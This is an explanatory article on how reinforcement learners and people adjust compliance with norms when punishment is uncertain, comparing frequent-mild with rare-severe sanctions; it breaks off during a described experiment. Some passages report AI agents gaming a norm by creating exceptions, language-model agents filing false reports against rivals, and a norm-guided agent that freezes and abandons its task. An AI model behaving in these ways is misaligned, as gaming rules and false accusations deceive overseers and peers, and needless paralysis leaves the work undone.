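# How reinforcement learners adjust compliance when punishment is uncertain

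## What is a sanction to an agent that learns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers also use it to study how norms take hold. If breaking a rule sometimes brings a punishment, the agent may learn to break the rule less often. But punishment is usually uncertain, because inspectors miss violations, the odds of punishment change over time, and innocent people are occasionally punished. An agent that starts without knowing the odds has to learn them from when it is punished and when it isn't. In the meantime, its behaviour can differ considerably from what would earn it the most reward given those odds.

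### How a reinforcement learner chooses

At each step the agent observes something about its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number and can be negative. The agent's policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Many agents base their policy on value estimates, written Q, which estimate the reward that each action brings. The agent revises an action's estimate after each outcome, and the learning rate, α, sets how much weight the newest outcome gets.

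In the simplest version of the problem, a single situation recurs and the agent can either comply or violate. An agent that always took the action with the higher Q might never find out that the other one was better. Most learners therefore explore, meaning they sometimes try an action that does not currently look best. In a common method, the agent takes the best-looking action most of the time and picks at random on a small share of steps, say one in ten. For an agent that has learned to comply, exploring means committing violations.

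To a basic reinforcement learner, a sanction is a bad outcome that tends to follow certain actions. The reward measures how well the last action turned out, but it does not identify the correct action or explain the outcome. A reward of -1 could be a penalty for breaking a rule or the result of bad luck, and the learner treats the two alike.

### Norms, violations and sanctions

A norm is a rule that classes some actions as violations and has sanctions behind it, though usage differs between fields. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) collects definitions from sociology, legal theory, game theory and the logic of obligation, and separates conventions from essential norms. Conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, need no enforcement because everyone wants to do what everyone else does. Essential norms cover cases where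 individual and collective interests conflict, and the review's example is carrying one's trash away instead of dropping it in the street. Deterrence matters for essential norms because an agent benefits from breaking them. The gain, g, is the extra reward the agent gets from a violation compared with complying, before any sanction.

A sanction is a loss of reward that someone imposes on an agent because they believe it broke a norm. The severity, s, is the size of that loss. The sanction probability, q, is the chance that a given violation brings a sanction, so the average loss per violation is qs, called the expected sanction. The violation rate, x, is the share of choices, or of agents, that break the norm, and the compliance rate is 1 - x.

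*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version of "because they hold that it broke a norm" for groups of reinforcement learners. An agent has a sanctioning opportunity whenever it can punish another agent. Punishing counts as disapproval, and not punishing counts as approval. The paper stipulates which events are sanctions, and every agent knows which ones they are. Other actions may reduce an agent's reward just as much without being sanctions. The paper illustrates this with the car horn. Drivers honk to admonish each other, but also to warn of danger, and a driver who receives a friendly warning may still feel punished by it. The intention behind the honk makes no difference to a learner that has only the reward to go on.

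The severity of a sanction can also come from the future rewards it takes away. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated populations of language-model agents that could report each other for breaking norms. In the simplest version, any report removed the reported agent, which received zero reward from then on. In a 15-round game, an agent removed in round 3 loses twelve rounds of reward and one removed in round 14 loses one, so the same formal penalty is about twelve times as severe in round 3.

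### When a violation stops paying

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. In the notation above, a violation can end in two ways. With probability q the agent collects g and loses s, and with probability 1 - q it keeps g. The average is

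q(g - s) + (1 - q)g = g - qs.

Complying is worth zero because g measures the gain relative to complying. A violation therefore loses reward on average when qs exceeds g, or equivalently when q exceeds g/s. This ratio is the deterrence threshold. If the penalty is twice the gain, it has to follow more than half of all violations. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, the threshold is above 1 and no amount of inspection is enough. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) derives the same ratio, in different notation, as the inspection rate that leaves a potential offender indifferent when inspectors also choose their moves.

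The derivation assumes risk neutrality, meaning that only the average outcome matters. Becker's general formula also allows for people who like or dislike risk, who would weigh q and s differently. A standard reinforcement learner aims to maximize average reward, so the risk-neutral condition is the right benchmark for its behavior once it has learned everything there is to learn.

Becker's policy conclusion from the risk-neutral case explains much of the interest in rare punishment. If offenders respond only to the product qs, an enforcer can cut q, raise s to match, and get the same number of offences while spending less on police and courts. In the limit, q is almost zero and s is enormous. Becker thought he saw a tendency like this in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Anglo-Saxon countries, where harsh punishments went with a low chance of capture. He also gave reasons to stop short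 of the limit. For example, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high, so raising s can lower q.

### Two regimes with the same expected sanction

A small numerical example makes the issue concrete. Let the gain from a violation be g = 1 and compare two enforcement regimes.

| | Frequent-mild | Rare-severe |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction probability, q | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Severity, s | 2 | 30 |
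| Expected sanction, qs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reward after an escape | +1 | +1 |
| Reward after a sanction | -1 | -29 |
| Average reward of a violation | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Deterrence threshold, g/s | 0.5 | about 0.033 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | about 0.87 | about 6.5 |

The regimes are equivalent under Becker's risk-neutral condition, because each has an expected sanction of one and a half times the gain, so a violation loses half a unit on average. But the individual outcomes are very different. Under the frequent-mild regime, three in four violations end in a loss, though never a large one. Under the rare-severe regime, 19 in 20 end with a small profit. The chance that ten violations in a row go unpunished is about 60 percent, and an agent that has just had such a run has seen no evidence that violating is a bad idea.

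Although Becker wrote that his approach does not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation" or other caricatures of economic theory, his formulas take the probability of punishment and the punishment itself as given. He supplies no rule by which a person comes to know them. A learner needs such a rule and data to apply it to.

A learner can gather data on sanctions by violating norms and bearing any sanctions that follow, or by watching others. *NormGym* (2026), a test environment for AI models, is built around watching. A newcomer with its own errands to complete enters a scene, such as a café, with 6 to 10 agents in all, most of them scripted. It has no access to the norm, but it sees each other agent's position, social group and action, and a red X that marks a sanctioned agent for one time step. Some norms apply only to certain social groups, so the newcomer has to work out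 whose sanctions are relevant to it.

An agent can easily watch others being punished, but it can estimate q only if it also sees the violations that nobody punished. A list of punishments doesn't show how many violations there were in total. Vinitsky and colleagues solve this by having the public record include every sanctioning opportunity, whether or not the agent chose to punish, but few real settings keep such a record.

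### Where the uncertainty comes from

"Uncertain punishment" can refer to four different things, and they call for different responses from a learner.

Chance detection is the randomness that remains when q is fixed and known. A violator in the rare-severe regime could know that q is exactly 0.05 and still not know whether the next violation will be punished. Experience does not reduce this randomness, which is the only uncertainty in the calculation of g - qs.

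A learner that doesn't know q can estimate it more precisely with more observations, but how many it needs depends heavily on the regime. In both regimes, q could fall by a third before violating broke even, from 0.75 to 0.5 in the frequent-mild regime and from 0.05 to about 0.033 in the rare-severe one. Over 100 violations in the frequent-mild regime, the expected number of sanctions would fall from 75 to 50, a difference far larger than chance variation. In the rare-severe regime it would fall from about 5 to about 3, and chance alone often moves the count by two. A learner could therefore commit 100 violations there and still be unable to tell whether violating is worthwhile. Severity may also be unknown, and in the rare-severe regime the learner first observes s only when the first sanction arrives.

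Old experience becomes misleading when q changes. For example, an inspectorate may lose its budget, or the agents that punish may themselves be learning when punishing is worth it. A learner then has to give recent outcomes extra weight, which leaves fewer effective observations for estimating the current q, a serious problem when punishment is rare.

Sanctions on compliant acts weaken the link between violating and losing reward. The false positive rate, f, is the chance that a compliant act brings a sanction. If mistaken sanctions are as severe as deserved ones, complying also loses the agent fs on average, and the condition for deterrence becomes (q - f)s > g. Deterrence therefore depends on the gap between q and f. In two of the three environments simulated by Ye and Steinhardt, a social media market and a contest between chatbots, the simplest reporting mechanism removed compliant agents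 nearly as fast as violators, because badly behaved agents filed false reports against their competitors. Half of each population consisted of bad actors by design, so this is a stress test, not an estimate of how often ordinary enforcement goes wrong. It shows that false positives can come from strategy as well as from error, and the sanctioned agent can't easily tell which.

### Who does the sanctioning

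A central enforcer is a single authority, such as a court or a platform operator, that detects violations and imposes penalties. It can choose q and s more or less directly, which is the situation Becker had in mind. Under peer sanctioning, the other agents in the population punish violations, which usually leaves them somewhat worse off. No one sets q, which results from many separate decisions. Suppose five witnesses see each violation and each decides independently whether to punish it. The chance of at least one sanction is about 75 percent if each witness punishes 24 percent of the time, and about 5 percent if each punishes 1 percent of the time.

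The cost of punishing matters because it gives every peer a reason to leave the punishing to someone else. In the public goods game of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where language-model agents can contribute to a common pot or free-ride on it, one punishment token costs the sender 1 and the target 3. A sanction of 30 would therefore cost its sender 10, while a sanction of 2 would cost less than 1. The average cost to senders per violation is 0.5 in both regimes, but in some populations many agents might pay the smaller amount and none the larger. In Becker's account, rare punishment saves money because less is spent on detection, but peers who happen to witness violations anyway may have little detection cost to save.

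### Complying because it pays and complying because it is the rule

So far the learner complies only when it would lose more by violating the norm than it would gain. Other designs represent norms separately from gains and losses. Among the architectures that Mahmoud and colleagues review, BOID (belief, obligation, intention and desire) stores obligations separately from desires and uses explicit policies to settle conflicts between them. Another, OP-RND, is much closer to Becker, because its agents choose tasks by their beliefs about the attached rewards and penalties. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) separates norms from reward in reinforcement learning. A compliance function returns 0 when an action respects a given norm and -1 when it does not, and the agent learns separate values for compliance and ordinary reward. A designer can then rank compliance first,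 so that no gain, however large, offsets a violation, and q and s no longer affect the decision.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, argue that human norm-following can be explained without a reward signal. On their account, people act by answering something like "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?", roughly as a language model continues a text. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behavior, but claim that their theory explains those effects more simply. Their argument rests on parsimony rather than experiment, so it doesn't rule out the reward-based account. It is still a reason to be cautious about applying findings from simple learners to people or language models.

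The two kinds of agent both comply under steady enforcement, so their behaviour there doesn't distinguish them. Stopping the sanctions to see which agents start to violate can also fail to distinguish them. If an agent's value estimate for violating is already below its estimate for complying and it no longer explores, it keeps complying because it never learns that the sanctions have ended.

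## How does one agent update after being punished or escaping punishment?

In the simplest reinforcement learner, the agent's only record of past sanctions is its value estimate for violating. It stores neither q nor s, and it keeps no count of how often it got away with something. After each violation it compares the reward with the estimate and moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward:

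Q ← Q + α(reward - Q).

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way on each violation.

If an agent has been breaking an unenforced norm for a long time, its estimate has settled at the gain, Q = 1, when enforcement begins. In the frequent-mild regime (q = 0.75, s = 2), a sanction leaves the agent with a reward of -1, so the prediction error is -2 and Q falls to 0.8. In the rare-severe regime (q = 0.05, s = 30), the reward is -29, the error is -30, and Q falls to -2. An escape brings +1 in either regime, which the agent already expected, so Q doesn't change. Escapes raise Q only after a sanction has lowered it. From -2, the first escape raises Q to -1.7, and it takes 11 escapes in a row to bring it above zero.

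### Where the estimate settles

Applying the update over and over produces a weighted average of past rewards. The newest outcome has weight α, the one before it α(1 - α), and so on backwards, with (1 - α)ⁿ left over for the starting value after n violations. Since the average reward from a violation is g - qs, the average estimate after n violations is

(g - qs) + (1 - α)ⁿ(Q₀ - (g - qs)),

where Q₀ is the starting value. The second term shrinks towards zero, so on average the learner arrives at g - qs, the same quantity that decides the matter in Becker's calculation.

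Any one learner's estimate keeps moving around that average. Statisticians call this kind of estimate an exponentially weighted moving average, and engineers use it to notice when a production process has drifted. The lecture notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derive its variance by squaring the weights and adding them up. In the case of sanctions, the only random element in the reward is whether the agent loses s, so a single violation has variance q(1 - q)s². The variance of the estimate after n violations is then

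α/(2 - α) · (1 - (1 - α)²ⁿ) · q(1 - q)s²,

and in the long run the middle factor goes to 1.

With α = 0.1, the first factor is 1/19, so the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of 19 outcomes. In the rare-severe regime, 19 violations bring slightly less than one sanction on average, so the estimate depends mostly on how recently the last sanction came. The true value is -0.5 in both regimes, but the estimate's long-run standard deviation is about 0.2 under frequent-mild enforcement and 1.5 under rare-severe enforcement. If the agent violates at every step, its estimate has the wrong sign about 1 percent of the time under frequent-mild enforcement and just under half the time under rare-severe enforcement.

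### How long learning takes

Starting from Q = 1, the average estimate after n violations is -0.5 + 1.5 × 0.9ⁿ. It falls below zero at the eleventh violation, when 0.9ⁿ first drops below one third. This calculation uses only the expected sanction, so the result is the same for both regimes, but individual learners' estimates are much closer to the average in one regime than in the other.

| With α = 0.1, starting from Q = 1 | Frequent-mild | Rare-severe |
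|---|---|---|
| Estimate after one sanction | 0.8 | -2 |
| Violations until the average estimate is below zero | 11 | 11 |
| Learners with no sanction by then | about 1 in 4 million | about 57% |
| Long-run average of the estimate | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Long-run standard deviation | about 0.2 | about 1.5 |

The 57 percent, which is 0.95 to the power 11, still have an estimate of exactly 1 because nothing has happened to change it. The other 43 percent average about -1.4. Hardly any learner in the rare-severe regime is near the average path, so the average is a poor guide to how many have learned to comply.

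A smaller learning rate reduces the noise in the estimate but slows learning. Suppose a designer wants the standard deviation of the estimate to be at most 0.25, half the distance between the true value and zero. In the frequent-mild regime, a learning rate of about 0.15 is low enough, and the average estimate crosses zero after 7 violations. In the rare-severe regime, the learning rate has to be about 0.003, and the average estimate takes about 376 violations to cross zero.

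Some learners instead set α to 1/n, which weights every past outcome equally and makes the noise shrink to zero over time. But these learners adjust slowly when q changes. An agent that has broken an unenforced norm 1,000 times would need more than 2,000 further violations under enforcement before its average fell below zero.

### From estimates to choices

An estimate affects behaviour only through a choice rule. For simplicity, we assume that complying has a known value of zero, so the agent only has to learn the value of violating.

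A greedy agent takes whichever action has the higher estimate. In the rare-severe regime, it violates until its first sanction, which takes 20 violations on average, and then stops because Q has dropped to -2. About one learner in ten commits 45 violations without being sanctioned. In the frequent-mild regime, a greedy agent commits at least seven violations before switching to compliance, even if every violation is sanctioned. A single large penalty is therefore very effective at stopping a greedy agent, but it would be just as effective if violating were in fact worthwhile for that agent.

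Suppose instead that the agent picks at random on one step in ten. Half of those picks are violations, so an agent that has learned to comply still violates on 5 percent of steps. After a rare-severe sanction, 11 of these exploratory violations without punishment raise the estimate enough to make violating look profitable again, and the agent returns to violating until the next sanction. The long-run violation rate works out to about 9 percent in the rare-severe regime and about 5 percent in the frequent-mild one, although the expected sanction is the same.

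Softmax choice makes the probability of an action rise smoothly with its estimate. With two actions and complying worth zero, the probability of violating is

1 / (1 + exp(-βQ)),

where β, the inverse temperature, controls how sharply the agent responds to differences in value. With β = 1, an agent that has correctly learned Q = -0.5 still violates 38 percent of the time. With β = 5 it violates about 8 percent of the time. A high violation rate can thus come from a low β as well as from a bad estimate of the odds, and more experience of sanctions will not fix it.

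Policy-gradient methods don't estimate the value of each action. The agent holds a numerical preference for each action and converts the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula. It then adjusts the preferences according to whether the reward exceeded a baseline, usually its recent average reward. For an agent that starts out violating half the time, with a baseline of zero and a step size of 0.1, one escape raises the probability of violating from 50 to about 52.5 percent, while one rare-severe sanction cuts it to about 5 percent. On average these updates move the agent towards higher reward, but the direction of any one update depends on luck. As violating becomes rarer, the agent also gets fewer chances to correct itself.

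### Estimating the odds directly

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of q. If it first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely and then sees k sanctions in n violations, its expected q is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If it knows s, it can compare this estimate with the deterrence threshold g/s.

The Bayesian learner treats ten escapes and a thousand escapes as very different amounts of evidence, whereas the simple value update leaves the agent that started at Q = 1 with the same estimate after either run. After 11 escapes under rare-severe stakes, the Bayesian learner still gives a probability of about two-thirds that q is above 0.033, the threshold above which violating loses reward. Its expected q drops below that threshold only after 29 escapes in a row. In the frequent-mild regime, where the threshold is 0.5, 11 escapes would leave a probability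 of only about 0.0002 that violating loses reward.

Keeping q apart from s also lets the Bayesian learner respond to announcements. If the authorities say they are doubling the penalty, it can recalculate at once, whereas a value learner has to receive the new penalty before it adjusts.

The weak point is the starting distribution, which matters most when sanctions are rare. A learner that started as if it had already seen one sanction in 20 violations would need only 11 escapes, instead of 29, to conclude that violating is better on average than complying. Neither number is the correct one, because a newcomer cannot work out by reasoning alone how strict an unfamiliar inspectorate is likely to be.

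The agent can also explore by Thompson sampling, drawing one value of q at random from its current beliefs and acting as if that value were true. After those 11 escapes in the rare-severe regime, it would put the probability that violating is worthwhile at about a third, so it would violate about a third of the time.

### Giving bad surprises a different weight

The analysis so far has assumed that a loss of 30 matters thirty times as much as a loss of 1. Many learning rules don't weight losses in proportion to their size, and under those rules the two regimes are not equivalent.

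One common variant uses one learning rate, α₊, when an outcome is better than expected and another, α₋, when it is worse. Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed it for machine learning in 2002, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) combines it with softmax choice to model people learning about options whose odds of reward can reverse.

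For sanctions, the result has a simple form. A sanction always comes as a bad surprise, and an escape comes as a good one unless the estimate is already at g. The estimate stops drifting when the upward pull of the escapes balances the downward pull of the sanctions:

α₊(1 - q)(g - Q) = α₋q(Q - g + s).

Writing w for the ratio α₋/α₊ and solving for Q gives

Q = g - s · wq / (wq + 1 - q).

This is the ordinary formula with q replaced by a distorted sanction probability, whose odds are w times the actual odds. If bad surprises count double, the learner ends up where a risk-neutral learner would if the odds of a sanction were twice as high.

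*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that if an agent repeatedly samples any bounded reward from a fixed distribution, and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, its estimate converges to an expectile instead of the mean. When the agent gives bad surprises more weight than good ones, the expectile is also the lowest average reward it could face if the true probabilities differed from the apparent ones by up to a set factor. A pessimistic learning rule therefore reaches the value a cautious planner would calculate, without doing any planning.

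The ratio w matters much more when sanctions are rare. The learner's estimated value of violating stays negative if w is above one third in the frequent-mild regime, but w must be above about 0.66 in the rare-severe regime. A learner that gives good surprises twice the weight of bad ones (w = 0.5) therefore values violating negatively in the first regime and positively in the second.

| How the learner values a violation | Frequent-mild | Rare-severe |
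|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Good surprises count double (w = 0.5) | -0.2 | +0.23 |
| Bad surprises count double (w = 2) | -0.71 | -1.86 |
| Prediction errors capped at 10 | -0.5 | +0.47 |
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | -1 | -29 |

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) reports fitted learning rates that are higher for good surprises than for bad ones, in both human participants and a language model. If that carried over to sanctions, rare but severe enforcement would deter less than its expected sanction suggests. But the ratio of the two rates can vary. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* cites a 2004 finding that people with Parkinson's disease learned more from negative outcomes when off their dopamine medication and more from positive ones when on it. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) reviews research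 suggesting that people with depression may learn less from good outcomes while still learning normally from bad ones. None of this work involved punishment for breaking a norm, so it shows that w varies but is little help in estimating w for someone deciding whether to dodge a fare.

The fourth row of the table is one example of a learner that passes its prediction error through a curve before using it. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, developed a Q-learning algorithm of this type and proved that it converges. With a suitable curve, it reproduces several known features of human choice, including different attitudes to risk for gains and for losses, and it fitted their participants' choices significantly better than the standard rule. The shape of the curve determines how much extra severity adds to deterrence. Programmers sometimes cap very large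 errors to keep training stable, and a cap of 10 would remove about two thirds of the effect of a rare-severe sanction. The learner would then keep estimating that violating is profitable, however many sanctions it received.

Distributional learners estimate the spread of possible rewards, for example by running many value estimates side by side, each with its own ratio w. The agent can then choose by the average, by the worst outcomes, or by a mixture of the two. The last row of the table uses the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes, called the conditional value-at-risk. An agent that chooses by this measure can comply even when violating has the higher average reward. If q fell to 0.02 with s still at 30, a violation would gain 0.4 on average, so a risk-neutral agent would violate, but the worst 5 percent of violations would average -11.

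### Constraints and rare penalties

Engineers who want robots and vehicles to avoid accidents face a similar problem, and they have done much of the recent work on rare penalties. Their usual approach is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a cost signal separate from the reward and maximizes reward while keeping expected cost within a limit. Many algorithms do this with an internal penalty weight that rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. If the cost counts violations, the learner in effect sets the severity of its own punishment, raising it until violations are rare enough.

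Like the product qs, a limit on the average cost neglects rare and possibly catastrophic events. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) point out this problem with the standard formulation in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. They replace the plain averages of reward and cost with risk-sensitive measures, and a designer can wrap their method around existing training algorithms.

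Rare risks are harder to measure than to write into the objective. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) want to limit the probability that an agent's total cost exceeds a set level. Counting how often this happens gives unstable estimates when the permitted probability is small, because the agent sees few such events. They show that estimates of the conditional value-at-risk have the same problem.

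Their alternative uses only the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost. Cantelli's inequality guarantees that the probability of exceeding the mean by λ or more is at most σ²/(σ² + λ²), whatever the shape of the distribution. In their tests, this was the only method that reliably kept within the limit in all three benchmark environments. However, the bound is cautious. For a single violation in the rare-severe regime, the mean sanction is 1.5 and the variance about 43, so the bound on the chance of losing 10 or more is 37 percent, while the true chance is 5 percent. Tangri and Calliess also claim stability specifically for settings where costs are dense, meaning that they arrive often, and a sanction on one violation in twenty does not meet that condition.

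*BCPPO* (2026) addresses the shortage of data more directly by training several cost predictors on different random subsets of the agent's experience and adding a penalty wherever they disagree. If the data contain one sanction, the predictors trained on it will predict a higher cost for the punished action than the others, and the penalty will make the agent more cautious about taking it. *BCPPO* sensibly does not treat the disagreement as a probability of disaster, since it reflects how the predictors were trained as well as how dangerous the action is.

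These methods all give more weight to observed sanctions, but they do much less for an agent that hasn't yet been sanctioned. If 11 violations have gone unpunished, the mean and variance of the observed penalties are both zero, and predictors trained on those outcomes have seen no sanctions that could make their predictions differ. In the running example, 57 percent of learners would be in that position. They need another source of caution, such as a pessimistic starting estimate or information about sanctions on other agents.

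According to *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), risk-averse agents tend to explore too little and settle for poor policies, and sometimes fail at their task altogether. Its method steers the agent towards situations where, given what it doesn't yet know, the reward might be high and the cost might be low, while adjusting the weight on cost to stay near the limit. This improved the balance of reward and cost in simulated control tasks and in a building-energy simulation. For an agent learning a norm, however, the same optimism would mean trying out violations that nobody has punished yet.

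### Scoring violations separately

The most radical change is to stop letting the agent weigh punishments against gains. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, trained agents to play a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man under a rule against eating ghosts, and described the approach as "effective regardless of the magnitude of the punishment we assign". That would be false for an ordinary learner, because eating a ghost was worth 200 points and a 1-point punishment would have changed almost nothing.

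Neufeld's agents learned separate values for the game score and for violations. A program called a normative supervisor translated the situation and the rules into formal logic, and a theorem prover checked whether the action was forbidden. If it was, the violation score received a fixed negative number, p.

Neufeld tested two ways of combining the violation score with the game score. The lexicographic agent ranks compliance first and uses the game score only to break ties. The scalarized agent multiplies the violation score by a weight and adds the result to the game score.

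The size of the penalty p does not affect which policies count as ethical. Replacing a penalty of -1 with one of -50 multiplies every policy's expected violation score by 50, so the policy with the best score remains the best. A lexicographic agent never compares p with the 200 points, so any negative value of p works.

The scalarized agent's decisions depend on the weight multiplied by p, and that product has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from violating. The designer doesn't have to choose a severity but still has to find a suitable weight. Neufeld relies on an earlier theorem that such a weight exists whenever full compliance is possible, and on an existing algorithm for finding it.

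All the experiments used p = -1, so they test whether the approach works at all, but only the proof supports the claim that the magnitude of p doesn't matter. Neufeld trained the agents for 9,000 games on a grid of 15 squares with one ghost, then tested them over 1,000 games.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
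| Either norm-guided agent | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary Q-learner with forbidden moves blocked | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Either norm-guided agent with forbidden moves blocked | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The two norm-guided agents learned the same policy, so their results are identical. They ate about a sixth as many ghosts as the ordinary learner and lost almost no points by doing so. They still ate roughly one ghost every seven games, even though the supervisor penalized every violation it detected. Most of these violations were avoidable, since the number fell nearly to zero when the supervisor also blocked forbidden moves during play. A proof about the best policy does not guarantee that a learner with limited training will find that policy.

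In a larger maze with two ghosts, the agents could not store a separate value for every situation and had to estimate values from a few features, such as whether a ghost was nearby. The scalarized agent did well, eating about 0.03 ghosts per game compared with 1.67 for the ordinary learner. The lexicographic agent stayed in its starting position, where it could not break the rule. When no gain can offset a violation, even a small estimated risk of one is enough to stop the agent from doing its job.

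The agent's features also limited what it could learn about the rule. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, the scalarized agent kept avoiding both ghosts because its features did not distinguish blue from orange. With separate features for each colour, it ate the blue ghost freely and mostly avoided the orange one.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, which builds on Neufeld's design, describes another risk, norm avoidance. An agent can learn to game a norm, for instance by creating a situation where an exception applies, and so gain the benefit without being scored as violating the norm.

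Neufeld did not test uncertain punishment, but the proof partly extends to it. If every violation has the same chance q of a penalty and compliant acts are never penalized, the uncertainty multiplies the expected violation score by q and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Before the first penalty, violating and complying have the same violation score, so a lexicographic agent chooses by game score and violates. After one penalty, the score for violating is below zero, and later unpunished violations bring it closer to zero without ever reaching it. In a simple repeated choice, a single penalty of any size would therefore permanently stop the agent from violating.

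That result depends on sanctions being even-handed. Suppose one route to a goal involves one violation with a 90 percent chance of a penalty, and another involves two violations with a 10 percent chance each. The agent can expect 0.9 penalties on the first route and 0.2 on the second, so even if it puts compliance above everything else, it would learn to take the route with more violations. Mistaken sanctions can also mislead an agent. If compliant acts sometimes bring a penalty, complying and violating both have negative scores, and an agent with a constant learning rate can rank violating above complying after an unlucky run.

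## Does the probability of punishment matter more than its severity?

Probability and severity matter equally to a risk-neutral learner with enough experience, because its value estimate comes to depend only on their product, qs.

Few learners have that much experience. Over a short run of violations, a learner usually receives close to the average penalty if sanctions are frequent and mild, but no penalty at all if they are rare and severe.

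### Judging by a handful of violations

Suppose a learner looks back at its last five violations and violates again if their average reward was positive. In the rare-severe regime (q = 0.05, s = 30), an escape brings 1 and a sanction brings -29. One sanction among the five pulls the average down to (4 - 29)/5 = -5, so violating looks worthwhile only if all five went unpunished. The chance of that is

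0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774.

In the frequent-mild regime (q = 0.75, s = 2), an escape brings 1 and a sanction brings -1, so violating looks worthwhile after three or more escapes out of five. Each violation has a 0.25 chance of escaping, which gives

10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.088 + 0.015 + 0.001 = 0.104.

Violating therefore looks worthwhile in about 77 percent of samples under one regime and about 10 percent under the other, although it loses half a unit on average under both. Longer memories reduce this error, but only slowly.

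| Violations the learner considers | Frequent-mild: violating looks worthwhile | Rare-severe: violating looks worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 95% |
| 5 | 10% | 77% |
| 11 | 3% | 57% |
| 21 | 0.6% | 34% |
| 101 | almost never | 25% |

Beyond a certain point, a more severe penalty does not deter this kind of learner any further. If the learner considers k violations and the penalty s is more than k times the gain from each, a single sanction makes the average negative. A sample is then misleading only if it contains no sanctions, which happens with probability (1 - q)ᵏ regardless of s. With five violations and a gain of 1, a penalty of 6 deters as well as a penalty of 3,000. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.10 cuts the share of misleading samples from 77 to 59 percent, even if the enforcer also halves the penalty, provided it stays above 5.

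Making punishment more frequent but less severe helps most when punishment is rare. If qs stays at 1.5, violating looks worthwhile in 77 percent of samples at q = 0.05, 24 percent at q = 0.25, 19 percent at q = 0.5 and 10 percent at q = 0.75. An enforcer who already catches a quarter of violations therefore has much less to gain from this change than one who catches 5 percent.

Psychologists who study repeated choice have proposed that people behave roughly this way. In the simplest version, a person recalls five past experiences at random and picks the option that did best in them. Roth, Plonsky and colleagues (2020) call this model the naïve sampler in *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement*. If q is constant, random recall gives the same percentages as using the last five violations. Erev and Marx (2023) report in *Humans as intuitive classifiers* that models that assume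 people rely on small samples have won four competitions to predict people's choices.

Poor memory is probably only part of the explanation. If people simply relied on their latest experiences, a rare large loss would put them off most strongly straight afterwards. Erev and Marx instead find that people are least put off three rounds after the loss and most put off 11 to 16 rounds after it. They suggest that people look for past situations that resemble the present one, including the sequence of recent outcomes. A sequence that contains a rare loss is also rare, so it has few precedents. In their worked example, someone deciding in round 64 would have about 5 similar experiences to go on if one of the last three rounds brought a loss, and about 44 if none did. Searching for patterns like this can be sensible when the odds change, but when q is fixed it ignores most of the evidence.

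### People who learn the odds by experience

*Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) describes four studies in which 816 students and online participants could repeatedly earn more money by reporting a false result. At first nobody checked. Then the experimenters announced random checks, with a fine for every false report they found. Some participants faced frequent checks and small fines, and others faced rare checks and large fines with the same expected value. The frequent checks reduced violations more, and the difference was greatest among participants who had cheated most while nobody was checking.

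The advantage of frequent checks was larger when inspections were rarer, and it disappeared when the probabilities were moderate. This is close to what the small-sample calculation predicts. It also counts against the simpler explanation that frequent inspection works better because being caught is unpleasant, whatever the fine. If that were the reason, frequent inspection should also have had an advantage at moderate probabilities.

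The rare-severe policy still worked poorly when participants were told the size of the fine in advance. ATS's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), a promotional article about the research, adds that they knew only the fine and not how often checks would happen, which is how most people encounter parking or tax enforcement. It also reports that when fewer than 10 percent of violations are caught, raising that rate by a few percentage points can reduce violations drastically. This is partly consistent with the five-violation learner, whose share of misleading samples falls by about four percentage points for each percentage point added to q near q = 0.05.

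A second experiment suggests another reason why frequency helps. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025), 267 people from 24 countries played an online game in which they earned points by clicking on two planets. Each click had an even chance of earning 100 points. Later, clicks on one planet could also attract pirate ships, which stole points. For half of the players, a click on that planet brought a pirate 40 percent of the time, and each attack took 10 percent of their points. For the other half, a pirate came 10 percent of the time and took 40 percent of their points. The expected loss was the same in both groups, and clicking on that planet was a losing strategy in both.

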